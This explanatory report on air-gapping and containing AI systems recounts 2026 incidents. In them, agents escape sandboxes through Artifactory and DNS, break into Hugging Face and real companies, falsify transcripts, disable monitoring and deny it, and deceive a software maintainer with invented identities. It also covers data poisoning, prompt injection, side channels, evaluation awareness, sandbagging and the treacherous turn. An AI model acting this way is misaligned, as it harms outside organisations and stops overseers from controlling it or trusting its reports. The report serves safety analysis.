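In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign that it linked to a group backed by North Korea (Park, 2026, *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*). The campaign's tools install surveillance software on victims' computers. The group again used removable media to reach isolated systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*.

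ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes a case closer to Davis-Besse. A group called Velvet Ant broke into internet-facing systems, then moved into networks that had no direct internet connection. It stayed in those networks, some of which belonged to critical infrastructure, for up to ten years. A network that attackers can reach this way isn't air-gapped, even if none of its computers has direct internet access.

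### Closing the known routes

The attackers in these cases crossed the barrier through a connection the defenders had overlooked or on media that people carried. Both are failures of everyday management. In 2026, AI agents escaped a sandbox through a different route, a service that the sandbox allowed them to contact.

An up-to-date list of every connection is the basic defence against a forgotten link, and physical inspection can show whether the list is right. For removable media, ESET calls removing or disabling USB ports the ultimate protection. If a site can't do without USB ports, ESET suggests enabling them only on the computers that need them, cleaning drives before use and preventing programs from running directly from a drive. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium*, part of a public catalogue of attack methods, also recommends software that detects and blocks the copying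 of sensitive data to USB devices.

These measures would have disrupted many of the known attacks. They are harder to apply at an AI site that takes in huge amounts of training data, because the few remaining ports would be in constant use. Such a site could route every delivery through a few dedicated machines that staff regularly wipe and rebuild.

Side channels such as sound, heat and radio emissions have carried data out of isolated computers at low rates in laboratory tests. Defences include shielding, soundproofing, power conditioning and a ban on wireless devices and microphones. In 2021, ESET found no publicly confirmed case of a real attack that used these channels, so it advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. That is sensible for most organisations, but the lack of public cases is weaker evidence about the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop, who may have methods years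 ahead of anything public. An attack that left no file on a drive would also be harder to discover afterwards.

### Why nobody can reliably screen incoming data

Data can harm an AI system even if it contains no malicious program. The SL5 draft calls material designed to make a model misbehave "adversarial content". This includes poisoned training data, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and images or other inputs altered to cause mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to treat all of it as malicious code. They require companies to screen anything a model might take in, including prompts, configuration files, audio and video. The stored web pages of an offline world would need screening too, since an agent will read them.

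The draft treats reliable detection as an unsolved problem. Detection is hard partly because poisoned data can look ordinary. A conventional virus has to contain instructions that a computer will run, and a scanner can look for those. A poisoned document may be normal text that has an effect only in combination with many others, and only after a model has trained on them, so nobody can test it by running it in a sandbox for a few minutes.

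The volume of data makes this worse. Suppose a company wants to bring in a billion documents, of which an attacker has planted 1,000. Its detector catches 90% of the planted documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about a million documents, of which 900, or roughly one in 1,100, are malicious. Checking them all at a minute each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. The other 100 planted documents would get no human review, because under the draft people review only the material in quarantine.

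The company could make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but then more planted documents would get through. Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set this balance, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data. Real figures could be much worse than the example's, because an attacker who obtains a copy of the detector can keep rewriting a document until it passes. The draft says detectors must resist such attempts, but lists how to test and certify this as another open question.

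Attackers might also combine poisoned data with tampered software. For instance, a model trained on poisoned data might approve code that contains a particular flaw, while a tampered update supplies that flaw. The model and the update might each pass inspection because neither would do much harm alone.

For now, the draft relies on keeping new data in staging, using the best detectors available and paying for research into better ones. It also requires companies to keep samples of the attacks they catch and record which version of a detector screened each item, so that they can scan old data again when detection improves significantly. By then, a model may already have learned from poisoned documents. Deleting the documents would not change its weights, so the company would have to retrain the model or find another way to remove what it had learned.

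## What happened when AI agents got out of restricted environments in 2026?

Developers used logical isolation for the agents that got out of restricted environments in 2026. Each environment kept some connection to the outside, so no agent crossed an air gap. Some agents exploited flaws in a service they had permission to use, while others used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. The table compares the three best-documented cases.

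| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, April to July | OpenAI, 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended isolation | No internet access and no contact between agents | Test networks with no internet access | An offline world in place of the live internet |
| Remaining connection | A shared store of software packages | Ordinary internet access | A lookup service that passed requests outside |
| Kind of weakness | Unknown flaws in permitted software | A misunderstanding about the set-up | A wrong setting |
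| Time until the developer noticed | 11 days after agents reached the internet | Up to about three months | 12 minutes |
| Main consequence | A break-in at Hugging Face | Break-ins at three organisations | Questions sent to a public chatbot |

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI switches off some of its models' safeguards when it tests how well they can hack, to measure their full ability. The sandbox is then the main protection for everyone else. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each agent worked in its own container, a software partition on a shared machine. Many tasks required extra software, so OpenAI let the agents request packages from Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own network.

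This arrangement was risky even before anyone found a flaw in Artifactory. The program could reach outside networks that the agents could not. Many agents also shared a login to it, which gave supposedly separate agents a common place to store files.

The first serious signs came during training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access at around that time.

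On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. Investigators then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.

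OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, before the people in charge of incident response had understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the episode as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

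After the repair, agents could still contact a program that had its own internet access. They reached the internet through the rebuilt version on 8 July, less than two days after it came online, and later used another flaw that nobody had known about.

### From the package store to Hugging Face

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the work of two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched for the tests, about 1,200 found a new message board on Artifactory and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

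Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells, but with fewer safeguards than customers get. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to persist with difficult tasks and to work with other agents.

On 9 July, one agent broke out of its sandbox and took control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's network controls worked as intended and blocked the agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet, but it then got around them through Artifactory, a permitted service.

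The agents then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the web. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the machines that serve its customers. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one cluster of computers. They went from running code on one machine to having high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used an account at another company to store stolen credentials and attack tools.

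Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about agents misusing the company's internal systems. The misuse involved other agents and had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but staff investigating it found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, which revealed OpenAI's part in the break-in.

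Besides escaping, those agents had gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems and set up new entry points that may have exposed some of those systems to internet traffic. In one run, agents regained access by using keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. An agent with this much control can change the settings that are supposed to isolate it, so OpenAI's redesign added controls meant to stop a compromised program from altering its own network boundary.

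METR's figures have some limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the events of May or the later damage to OpenAI's own systems. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable" to analyse them. The message count is more reliable because it comes from a direct copy of the main board.

### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

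The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

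OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag and reject any that came from cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

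On either account, leaving the sandbox was a way to pass a test. Earlier training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the research model. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will stay within its restrictions just because its task is harmless.

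Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated misreported at least one command, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Reading an agent's transcript is therefore a reliable way to check isolation only if the transcript comes from a system the agent cannot edit.

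### Open connections in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

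The security company Irregular provided the test environments in these cases. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the machines with internet access, so Claude did not have to get past a barrier. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. When Claude came across real computers, it generally treated them as part of the exercise.

The most serious case involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not easily reach its simulated target, so it attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

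In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's network. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the year shown on the computers was 2026.

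An unreleased research model caused the third incident. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it determined that the company was not part of the test. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better to evidence that a target is outside the test, but the three incidents happened in different situations, so they are not a controlled comparison.

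The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified all three cases by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic concedes that it could have found the problem sooner by checking every internet route before the tests or monitoring the logs live.

It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. That is a fair account of how Claude reached the internet, but it is less convincing for the four runs that continued after Claude had recognised a real company. The false instruction also made the mistake more dangerous, because a model told that it may be online has reason to be careful about what it attacks.

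### Cases with less detail

Companies do not always disclose such events promptly. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely resembled the approach to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

OpenAI's continuing review found more incidents. According to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları DNS protokolü üzerinden internete sızdı*, agents had uploaded 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users to outside hosting sites. They had also made unusual attempts to access the websites of several US government bodies, including the Department of Education and the Census Bureau. Officials said there was no evidence that the agents had reached sensitive data. OpenAI said the review covered petabytes of records and could take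 months.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to make a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute. The attempt failed, and the institute considered it unsanctioned. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* mentions that Google has also had reports of misbehaving AI, but does not describe what isolation Google was using.

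### A fast alert and a slow stop

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored access one workload at a time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release. In the next training run that went wrong, OpenAI had replaced the live internet with an offline environment.

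On 20 September, a research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, the model's search tool covered only stored pages and did not provide enough information. The model tried the ordinary search engines, but the environment blocked them. It then found that the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, still exchanged data with the outside. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* attributes this gap to an incorrect setting.

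The model used this route to contact a public chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France, apparently to see whether the route worked, and got the right answer. It later sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from its task and four were about ways to get wider access to the web. It still could not identify the author and told the user so.

The damage was minor compared with July's, but a very limited connection was enough to send information out and get useful answers back. A cap on outgoing data does not stop messages this short.

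The first outside answer arrived at 09:50. The monitoring system issued its most urgent type of alert at 10:02, and a human reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05. Diario TI reports that the run should then have stopped automatically but did not. According to Yeniçağ, someone stopped it by hand at 12:34, about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI had set out a stricter rule in its August report: staff who received such an alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That would have meant a pause by about 10:35. OpenAI also claimed in the report that the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The September case makes an early alert in July plausible, but it also shows that hours can pass between an alert and a stop. In July, the agents had spread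 through several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, so a delay of nearly three hours could have mattered a great deal.

OpenAI also reviewed its records and found similar earlier attempts. DonanımHaber reports that the monitoring had failed to detect some of them properly, so the 12-minute alert may have been better than usual.

OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, restricted lookups to approved names and abandoned training that model. It also paused training of its most capable models, along with tests and other uses that involved tools.

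### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI restarted this training on 1 October and explained its new approach in a post on 23 October. It now trains its most advanced models, and runs most of its tests, without access to the live internet. The models practise searching, browsing and using applications in an offline environment. They can still use browsers and run code, but may communicate only with approved agents. Engadget notes that OpenAI plans to continue this until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", without saying what those safeguards would be.

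The training systems are not air-gapped. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept some connections for measurements, logs and authentication (checking users' identities). OpenAI's researchers also still control experiments remotely, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. The 20 September escape went through a supporting service that still had an outside connection.

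Anthropic had introduced restrictions about two weeks earlier, though accounts of their scope differ. Clubic says the company cut internet access for all its internal tests. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing TechCrunch, says only that Anthropic began limiting live internet access for its newest models. Cutting access for all internal tests would close the route Claude used in the three incidents. Limiting it only for the newest models could leave older ones online, and the most serious incident involved the oldest of the three models.

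### What OpenAI's own agents found

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its training environment. Diario TI reports that they worked on isolated copies of the company's infrastructure, with access to its code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal boundaries. The test was demanding because the agents started with more information than an ordinary agent would have.

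The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that OpenAI had kept connected, which gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines. Some of the flaws were in software that many other organisations use, including the compression program Brotli. OpenAI says it has reported its findings to the software makers, installed fixes and tightened its network restrictions.

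The red team also found a side channel. In a test described by The Vanguard USA, agents on separate virtual machines had to exchange secrets without a network connection, and they did so by affecting and measuring how quickly a shared processor retrieved data. The secrets were artificial and the agents had been told to communicate, but the test confirms that agents can find and use the kind of side channel that Babcock and colleagues could only speculate about in 2017. OpenAI responded by adding checks for this kind of communication to its monitoring.

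ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's main claim about the results, that the agents found no route to the internet that "they could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This can be true even though almost every connected service had a weakness, because it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

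OpenAI's claim depends on its monitors, and there are reasons to doubt them. On 20 September, the monitors raised an alert but the run continued. In early October, two of OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring during ordinary programming work. Clubic reports that one switched off alerts to the security team, while the other removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. OpenAI concluded that both had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. These agents were working on internal code, not in the offline training environment, but a similar change there would remove the protection that OpenAI's claim relies on.

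OpenAI now requires extensive red-teaming in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training and testing can go ahead. This provides useful evidence for a premise of the isolation argument by Clymer and colleagues, that no unintended channels exist, because the attackers are capable and have inside knowledge. But the red team uses OpenAI's existing models, and the next training run may produce a model that is better at hacking. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

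### Would an air gap have held?

An air gap would have blocked the routes that the agents used in all three main cases. Artifactory could not have relayed requests to the internet, and neither could the lookup service that the model used in September. At Anthropic, a misunderstanding about settings would not have put machines online if they had no outside link. Someone could still have connected them by mistake, as the consultant's line at Davis-Besse shows, but an inspection of the cables could have revealed the connection.

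The cases are therefore strong evidence against relying on an allow-list or a network setting to contain a capable agent. None of the agents faced an air gap, so the cases provide no direct evidence of how well one would contain them. An agent behind an air gap might try the remaining routes out, such as the drives that staff carry or the staff themselves.

An air gap around the whole site would also have failed to stop much of July's activity. The agents could still have found one another on Artifactory, taken control of it and tampered with their transcripts, because this all happened on OpenAI's own network. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to isolate the agents from one another as well as from the internet. The red team demonstrated that even separate virtual machines are not enough if they share a processor. Physically isolating the agents would require separate hardware for each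 one, which is difficult when a test launches tens of thousands of them.

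## What changes when an isolated system is connected?

An air gap protects outsiders only while it lasts, and many developers isolate a model just for training or testing. Once they connect it, a safety case that relied on isolation no longer applies. They could replace the air gap with other restrictions, such as constant monitoring, or argue for the model's safety in a different way. Clymer and colleagues describe three such arguments. In an inability argument, developers claim that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a trustworthiness argument, they claim that it could, but that it reliably behaves as they intend. In a deference argument, they rely on AI advisers whose credibility they have already established.

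Months of good behaviour in isolation lend a little support to the argument that a model is trustworthy, since a model that misbehaves in isolation will probably also misbehave once connected. But good behaviour may still not continue after connection, because the connection changes what the model encounters, what its actions can do, and possibly how it chooses to act.

### New inputs, tools and users

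Clymer and colleagues use the term "distribution shift" for a model working in an environment unlike the one where its developers tested it. They also warn of "black swans", inputs that cause catastrophic misbehavior and are too rare to appear in testing but common enough to turn up in use. A system tested at an isolated site is prone to both problems once it is connected, because the site's staff chose everything that came in, while the live web changes constantly and reacts to what an agent does.

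Users also combine a model with other software, for instance to give it a memory or let it work for days, and a red team is unlikely to find the most effective combinations beforehand. New tools can also make an existing behaviour harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports deliberately difficult tests in simulated workplaces. Astra, released in September 2026, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%, or 4.3% when its instructions set out when to ask for approval. No real money is spent when this happens offline, but the same model with access to a real shop would be spending a customer's money.

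At an isolated site, only staff write to the model. Connecting it to the public exposes it to people who want to misuse it, and together they may put far more effort into jailbreaks than any test team. Outsiders can also hide instructions in web pages or emails that an agent will read, an attack called prompt injection. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 330 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

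Newer models are not always better at refusing malicious requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused such requests less often than any other model compared, in tests of agents without the extra safeguards that the company applies in production.

A connected agent may also meet other agents. OpenAI tested this with a simulated message board that contained improper instructions, such as instructions to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them, a clear improvement. OpenAI notes that its tests don't measure how readily agents working for the same user contact one another, which it had seen happen internally.

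Some consequences can't occur while a model is isolated. For example, it can't recruit a stranger or get its code into software that thousands of companies use. If it tries, the log may show only a failed connection, which is easy to dismiss as a harmless error.

### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first reported sign of it to Claude 3 Opus in 2024. During a test, the model wrote that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to see whether it was paying attention. A later benchmark tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use. The best result was equivalent to picking out the test from a random pair, one of each kind, 83% of the time. For transcripts of agents at work, the best result was 95%.

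Isolation can make a test easier for a model to recognise. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI found that stronger models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent answers from tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke them. An offline test environment can contain all of these. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that some awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the UK AI Security Institute's tests involve high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life.

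Developers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often its written reasoning mentions being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The rates in OpenAI's 2026 system card are higher for Apollo's tests but much lower for a simulation of OpenAI's own coding work.

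| Model | Setting | Share that mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| Several models | Real coding work | 0.76% |

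Apollo had three days for its tests. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given Astra's high level of awareness and the limited time.

The simulation was more convincing because OpenAI built it from records of real tasks. When a second model was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; guessing at random would give 50%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most safety tests as in ordinary use, but it warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

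Studies of models' internal activity show that this happens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates this activity into text. During a long simulated conversation with a user who needed emotional support, an early version of the model internally represented the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. It behaved well in that case, but in others it internally treated the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six models it examined.

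Awareness seems to be rising. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and his *Gemini 4 Argon* describes a large increase in Google's newest model.

It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Infobae reports a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to prompt injection, perhaps because they mistook the genuine warnings for an attack. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, but the study shows that a test can make a model look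 worse than it is.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews other evidence that the effect is often small. In one study, only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on the context they thought they were in. Another study found that models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

A model can also mistake reality for a test, as Claude did when it attacked real companies in 2026. A model trained entirely on stored copies of the web has some reason to expect that every website is a copy. Anthropic now measures how readily its models take harmful actions after concluding that their situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 took such actions significantly less often than Mythos 5.

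### The treacherous turn

A model might also behave well in isolation because it is waiting to get out. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom objected to a plan to keep an AI in a controlled environment and release it only if it behaved well. He argued that an AI with harmful goals would also have a reason to behave well, because it would want to be released. If it rebelled while it was weak, its makers would stop it, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would cooperate until it was strong enough to succeed. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the treacherous turn.

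If the argument is right, more testing of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose developers think there is a 1% chance that their model is waiting in this way. A trustworthy model and a waiting one would both pass every test, so the chance would still be 1% after a thousand passes.

Bostrom also described a version without deception. An AI built to please its makers might do so in ordinary ways while it was weak, then switch to manipulating their brains once it could, with no change in its goal. This version may matter more for current systems, because connecting a model gives it many new options at once.

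The deceptive version requires a model that can recognise a test, can behave differently outside it, and has a goal it would wait to pursue. There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests, and some evidence that they can behave differently outside them. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests on purpose, Astra could do so in ways that evaded monitors designed to catch this.

A model could also misbehave so rarely that testing would probably miss it. Anthropic checked for this ability by asking models to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. In 4,000 samples, a model that followed the instruction would do it about 40 times. Mythos 5.1 managed some of these actions when the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for making one. In three settings where models had to find their own randomness, neither Mythos 5.1 nor any other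 model tested ever took the action, so this strategy seems to be beyond current models unless they get help.

There is much less evidence that AI systems have hidden long-term goals. The agents that escaped in 2026 were mostly trying to complete the tasks they had been given. OpenAI has a severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and says that only false alarms and artificial tests have triggered it. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception.

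These results are reassuring mainly about models that hide their intentions badly, because a model that hides them well would produce the same clean record until it acted. Clymer and colleagues expect that ruling out such a model will probably take fundamental research advances. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the hacking-test incidents, not to signs of a hidden plan.

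### What do 3,000 clean runs prove?

Even a model with nothing to hide may fail too rarely for a test to catch. If it fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on 0.1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. A model with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For any large number n of runs without a failure, this bound is about 3 divided by n.

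A rate of 0.1% is low for a test, but in a service with a million runs a day it means about 1,000 occurrences a day (see the table).

| Clean runs in testing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but rates just below 0.1% do occur. In its simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags (0.063%) for Astra, for actions such as using a login without permission. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would have a 15% chance of missing the behaviour, and a million runs would produce about 630 cases.

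Testing alone cannot show that a system is safe from catastrophic failure. Suppose a system runs a million times a day, any single failure would be catastrophic, and the developer wants at most a 0.1% chance of a failure in a year. The failure rate would have to be below about three in a trillion runs, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.1 trillion runs without a failure.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If a developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and a model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the test contains only about 30 independent results. The upper bound would then be 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Failures may also cluster once the model is in use, because every copy has the same weights and a new kind of input could affect thousands of copies on the same day.

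The bound applies only to conditions like those tested. If the developer ran all 3,000 tests without internet access, the result gives no bound on how often the model would misuse internet access.

### The UK tests with the internet switched on

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise hacking. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

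Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included at least one unsanctioned action. These runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, as well as accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

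In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

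No agent escaped from the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems, so the incident tested how the agents behaved when connected rather than whether the sandbox could contain them. On an air-gapped range, the agents could not have reached the maintainer, and AISI might never have learned that they would try to deceive a maintainer.

Several conditions made misbehaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against other people. Some agents still misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real, so 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often they would misbehave in ordinary use.

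AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It has since decided to monitor tests live and to require a positive reason each time it grants internet access.

AISI then built a simulated version, in which Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. In OpenAI's own test of whether models exceed their assigned scope, Astra did so in 0% of cases. The rate therefore varied with the test and its wording, and a clear instruction evidently helps a great deal. But Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, so nobody knows whether any of these rates would hold on the live internet.

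### Old weaknesses become reachable

The computers around the model also need preparation before the system is connected. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan lists outdated systems, inconsistent patching and insecurely designed software among the long-standing weaknesses of ordinary networks. An isolated site may have more of these weaknesses, because its owners have relied on the air gap to keep attackers away.

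Missed patches are the most predictable problem. A site that has postponed updates for a year may have hundreds of known flaws, and connecting it exposes them all at once. Attackers may have had months to study published descriptions of these flaws, so staff need to update every machine before connecting it.

Internal passwords may be weak, or many people and programs may share one. This is a risk even on an isolated network, but once the network is connected, a single stolen password can let an outsider in. Some internal software may not require a password, because its designers assumed that any machine able to reach it belonged to the site. Patching won't fix such software, since it works as designed. The owner has to replace it, put a separate access check in front of it, or leave it on a network that stays isolated.

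Connections also tend to outlast their purpose. An engineer might open a link for one large transfer and leave it open in case it is needed again. A year later, everyone may have forgotten it, as with the consultant's line at Davis-Besse. Each temporary link should have a named owner and a date when it closes automatically.

A connection can also activate malicious code or a backdoor that was already inside the system. It may be safer to build a new network for connected use and leave the old one isolated. The weights can stay in their enclave, with only the model's answers crossing to the new network.

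### What disconnecting again can undo

A connection can quickly undo the benefit of years of isolation. Over a fast link, even a very large model's weights could be transferred out within hours. Disconnecting afterwards stops further losses but doesn't recover data that has already left.

| What happened while connected | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|
| An agent was controlling an outside computer | End the session, though programs it installed may keep running |
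| Someone stole passwords | Replace them |
| An agent changed files or its own stored memory | Restore earlier copies |
| The model learned from harmful live data | Return to weights saved before the connection |
| An agent published code or private data | Ask for its removal, without reaching copies that others have made |
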